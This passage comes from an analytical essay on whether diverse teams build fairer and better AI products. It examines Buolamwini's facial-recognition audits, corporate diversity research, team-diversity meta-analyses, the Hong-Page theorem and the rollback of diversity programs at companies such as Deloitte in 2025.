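Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known example of someone noticing such bias. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), she had put together an ethnically diverse team to build a device that used a commercial face-analysis program. The program worked so poorly on darker skin that a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the device. Buolamwini then submitted photos of herself to several such programs. Some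 found no face, and the rest consistently got her gender wrong.

Buolamwini's experience supports Ammanath's view that people notice failures that affect them. It also shows the limits of a diverse team, because her team had bought the faulty part from outside and could only work around it. Many companies that build products on another firm's AI model are in the same position.

### Getting a fault fixed

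Buolamwini went on to test the programs systematically in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which measured how often three commercial systems misjudged a person's gender. The test photos included many more women and dark-skinned people than usual. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This subgroup testing combined skin type with gender. Separate averages for women and for dark-skinned people would have obscured how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women.

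Publishing the results prompted IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese face-recognition service, to update their systems within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies could hardly have changed the make-up of their workforces much in that time, so the improvement probably came from better data and retraining.

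The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% and 22.50%, even though both companies could have read *Gender Shades* and checked their own products. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for either company, so both may have improved somewhat. But the contrast with the companies named in the original audit suggests that public embarrassment pushed companies to act more than knowledge of the problem did.

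Buolamwini says in Popular Science's *How this programmer and poet thinks we should tackle racially biased AI* that developers who knew their product did badly on dark-skinned faces didn't necessarily fix it, because the work needed a large investment and their institutions gave them little support. More often than not, she says, it was "a question of priority". She thinks hiring more diverse staff can lend perspective, but that diverse programmers cannot build an unbiased product from a biased dataset.

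The auditors had a tie to Microsoft, one of the companies they tested, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Diversity is still relevant, since Buolamwini started looking because the programs had failed on her own face. But IBM and Face++ fixed much of the fault without either woman on their teams.

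## Whether diverse teams build better AI products

Ammanath's third claim is that diverse teams build AI products that work better, which is a separate question from whether the products are fair. Software that misses half of all jet-engine failures is a bad product even if it treats no group of people worse than another. She has said that without diverse teams AI will be "brittle, incomplete and not robust". In her *Disruption* essay, she adds that AI needs diversity "for its own advancement" and not only for ethical reasons.

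### Talent, knowledge and viewpoint

Ammanath tends to run together three reasons why diversity should improve a product, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest argument for diverse teams is that a company with more people to choose from should find better ones. In her Deloitte profile, Ammanath warns against leaving "50 percent of our intellectual capital" out of AI. This argument would hold even if women and men thought exactly alike. A researcher could test it by comparing the people a company hired before and after it widened its search.

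How much talent AI loses depends on how many women work in it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally able women apply for 100 jobs, and ability follows a bell curve. The best 100 men would average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely ability varies), while the best 100 people of either sex would average 2.06. If 26 of the 100 hires were women, matching the World Economic Forum's 2019 share, the best 74 men and best 26 women would average 2.01. In this example, about four fifths of the gain comes from going from no women to 26%. The real loss could be much larger if companies overlook the most able women, or if girls who would have been good at the work never study the subject.

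Her jet-engine example is about knowledge of the field. Engines tend to run hotter as they wear, and cooler again after mechanics clean them. Someone who only builds models might not know about the cleaning, and might train a program to treat a freshly washed engine as a new one. A turbine engineer would probably catch the mistake. The best evidence would come from building the same product with and without such an expert and testing both versions on engines that weren't used in training. The example is a good argument for hiring domain experts, but not for gender diversity, because an all-male team of turbine engineers would have the same knowledge.

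The third reason is variety of viewpoint. People with equal ability and knowledge may still approach a problem differently, so one sees a solution that another misses. The experiment with 400 engineers showed a version of this, since averaging a man's and a woman's predictions worked better than averaging two men's. To test it on whole teams, researchers would have to compare equally skilled teams that differed only in their mix of people, and ideally assign the members at random.

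### The business case

The *Women in AI* paper from Ammanath's institute at Deloitte claims that gender diversity "drives" productivity, profitability and market value, particularly when the women are in leadership positions. It cites three pieces of research:

- Goldman Sachs found that companies with at least one "diverse" board member gained 44% in share price in their first year after going public, compared with 13% for companies with none. Goldman did not define "diverse" but said the emphasis was on women.
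- An index from MSCI, a financial data company, showed higher returns since 2016 for companies that gave priority to gender diversity among their executives and directors.
- A *Harvard Business Review* study of Western European companies found that a 10% increase in the ratio of women to men in the workforce went with a 7% increase in market value.

None of these results shows that hiring women caused the gain. A profitable company can afford to recruit more widely, offer better parental leave and keep more of its women, so the profit may have come first. Or something else may cause both. For example, a fast-growing industry might happen to employ more women than a declining one. The 7% figure is also hard to believe as cause and effect. If the same relationship held across the whole range, a company that went from 40 women per 100 men to equal numbers would nearly double its market value.

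The research also does not directly test Ammanath's claim. Directors rarely build products, and a company's share price depends on much besides how well its products work. Deloitte's survey respondents agreed that more diverse designers and developers would benefit AI, but that is only their opinion.

The consulting firm McKinsey has published the best-known research of this kind, in four reports between 2015 and 2023. Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to reproduce its findings on the race and ethnicity of executives. McKinsey would not share its data or the names of the companies it had studied, so Green and Hand applied its method to companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms.

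The method ranks companies by how evenly their executives are spread across racial and ethnic groups. It then compares the share of companies in the most and least diverse quarters that have a profit margin above their industry's median. In McKinsey's 2015 report, that share was 61% for the most diverse North American companies and 41% for the least diverse. Green and Hand got 54.0% and 51.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also tried other measures of diversity and financial success. Of 40 overlapping tests, 37 showed no significant relationship, one a positive relationship and two a negative one.

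With about 125 companies in each quartile, the gap of 2.8 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with an advantage as large as McKinsey's 20 points, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Green and Hand also judged race from photographs and names, as McKinsey had in 2015, and they looked only at large US companies.

Their objection to McKinsey's timing matters more. McKinsey measured profits over the four or five years *before* it counted the executives, so its figures are better suited to showing that success leads to diversity than the reverse. McKinsey acknowledges in its reports that correlation is not causation, and in one of them that successful companies may be better able to attract diverse talent. In a separate study with Sekou Bermiss, Green and Hand tested whether executives' diversity predicted the next year's results.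 Just under 4% of 270 estimates were statistically significant, about the share expected if there were no relationship.

### What happens in teams

Studies of teams are closer to Ammanath's claim than studies of boards. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest review of them, a meta-analysis that combines 2,638 estimates from 615 reports. It includes research in Chinese and other languages that earlier reviews had mostly missed.

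Wallrich and colleagues found that diverse teams did better on average, but only by a tiny amount. They measured this with a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Before seeing the results, they decided to treat anything below 0.1 as too small to matter.

| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation with performance | Chance that a more diverse team is in the better half |
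|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, race | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education, degree, values | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Job function, time at the company | 0.042 | 51.3% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance that a team with above-median diversity also has above-median performance, assuming that diversity and performance both follow bell curves. A chance of 50% would mean that diversity made no difference.

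Results varied widely around the averages, with some studies finding substantial benefits and others substantial harm. This fits the field's two main theories, which are that different people bring more ideas and that they may find it harder to trust and understand one another. Most of the studies observed existing teams, so some teams may have become more diverse because they were successful. Also, 43% of the estimates concerned top management rather than people who build things.

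The correlation was higher where new ideas are likely to be useful. It was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for other teams, and it was 0.056 when the outcome was creativity or innovation. The link for cognitive and job-related diversity was also stronger on complex tasks, and teams benefited more from diversity in countries where people accept less inequality of power. Building an AI product is research and development, so 0.058 is probably the best guide to Ammanath's case. A correlation of that size would put a more diverse team in the better half of teams 51.8% of the time. But the link for demographic diversity was no stronger in research and development, creative work or complex tasks.

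This is only weak evidence for Ammanath's wide definition of diversity over the narrow one. Teams that mixed degrees, job functions or nationalities did slightly better, while mixing races made no significant difference. On that result, adding a nurse or a lawyer to a team would help slightly more than adding another programmer of a different race. But when Wallrich and colleagues kept only objective measures of performance, demographic and job-related diversity had the same correlation with performance, 0.025. "Cognitive" diversity in these studies mostly meant education, which is a poor measure of how people think. Wallrich and colleagues also examined one trait at a time, whereas Ammanath wants teams that differ in many ways at once.

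Gender was an exception among the demographic traits, with a small but significant positive correlation. The researchers suggest that this may come from recruiting talented women whom other employers overlook, rather than from women bringing a different viewpoint. They acknowledge that this is a guess, but if it is right, the result supports Ammanath's argument about talent.

### Can a diverse group beat the best people?

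The argument for varied viewpoints also has a mathematical form. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each problem-solver was a simple program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the numbers that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps helped. The next member of the group then continued from there.

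Groups of ten programs chosen at random reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best programs, even though the randomly chosen programs were individually worse. The best programs tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random group usually included a program that could move on.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same moral. It assumes that:

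1. No problem-solver ever makes a solution worse.
2. None of them can always find the best solution alone.
3. Whenever one gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
4. There is a single best problem-solver.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the top performers from a much larger random pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. In her example, the theorem's assumptions guarantee that six problem-solvers can always find the best solution together. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, but the fifty "best" from 10,000 draws will almost certainly be copies of the top one, which all get stuck in the same place. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant,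 so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, because groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random ones.

Some of these objections have answers. Hong and Page had written that the identical copies came from simplifying the proof, and that in a more general version the best performers are only similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that an extra condition about ties repairs the theorem, and that other diverse groups regularly beat random ones. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

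But Grim and colleagues also found a more serious limit, which is that groups of experts usually beat diverse groups when skill carries over from one problem to the next. The researchers created this condition by making neighboring numbers on the circle more alike. When the numbers are random, doing well once is mostly luck, and the best program on one circle may be poor on the next. Real experts can use what they learned from one problem on similar ones. This is surely true of jet engines, because someone who knows how one model wears out has a head start on the next.

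*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) renews Thompson's criticism and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* argues that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

Even if the theorem were perfect, it would support only part of Ammanath's case, because it concerns differences in how people solve problems, which Hong and Page distinguish from differences in gender or race. They think the two may be connected, but warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust, problems that don't arise among their programs.

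### The retreat from diversity programs

Since early 2025, many large US companies have cut back their workforce diversity programs. In February 2025, Google told employees that it would drop its "aspirational goals" for representation, according to Bloomberg's *Google Ends Diversity Goals for Its Workforce in Trump Era* (2025). A week later, Fortune's *From Google to Goldman Sachs, here are the top U.S. companies backtracking* (2025) listed Google among the companies cutting back.

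Deloitte US, where Ammanath works, was one of those that pulled back. Its *DEI Transparency Report* had set a goal of making the firm's US workforce 45% female by 2025. On February 10, 2025, staff learned that the firm would end its diversity goals, the report and its diversity programming, according to CFO Brew's *Deloitte rolls back DEI programs* (2025).

*Deloitte asks consultants to US government to remove gender pronouns from emails* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the firm told staff it had acted after reviewing "all pertinent government directives". President Donald Trump had issued an executive order against diversity initiatives, and Deloitte, which had received $3.2 billion in federal funds in its last fiscal year, had a lot to lose. NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society, reports that KPMG, another large federal contractor, also dropped its numerical goals for race and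 gender. Because Deloitte's stated reason was compliance rather than disappointing results, its decision isn't evidence about whether diverse teams build better products.

The retreat matters least for Ammanath's jet-engine argument, because a company can hire a turbine engineer or consult a nurse without a diversity program and has a commercial reason to do so. It can also get some variety of viewpoint by mixing professions, though mixing genders and races may be harder without the programs. Her argument about talent depends most on the programs, because companies must find able women whom their usual recruiting misses. They could still do this by advertising more widely or visiting more colleges, but without a goal or a published report, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they have.
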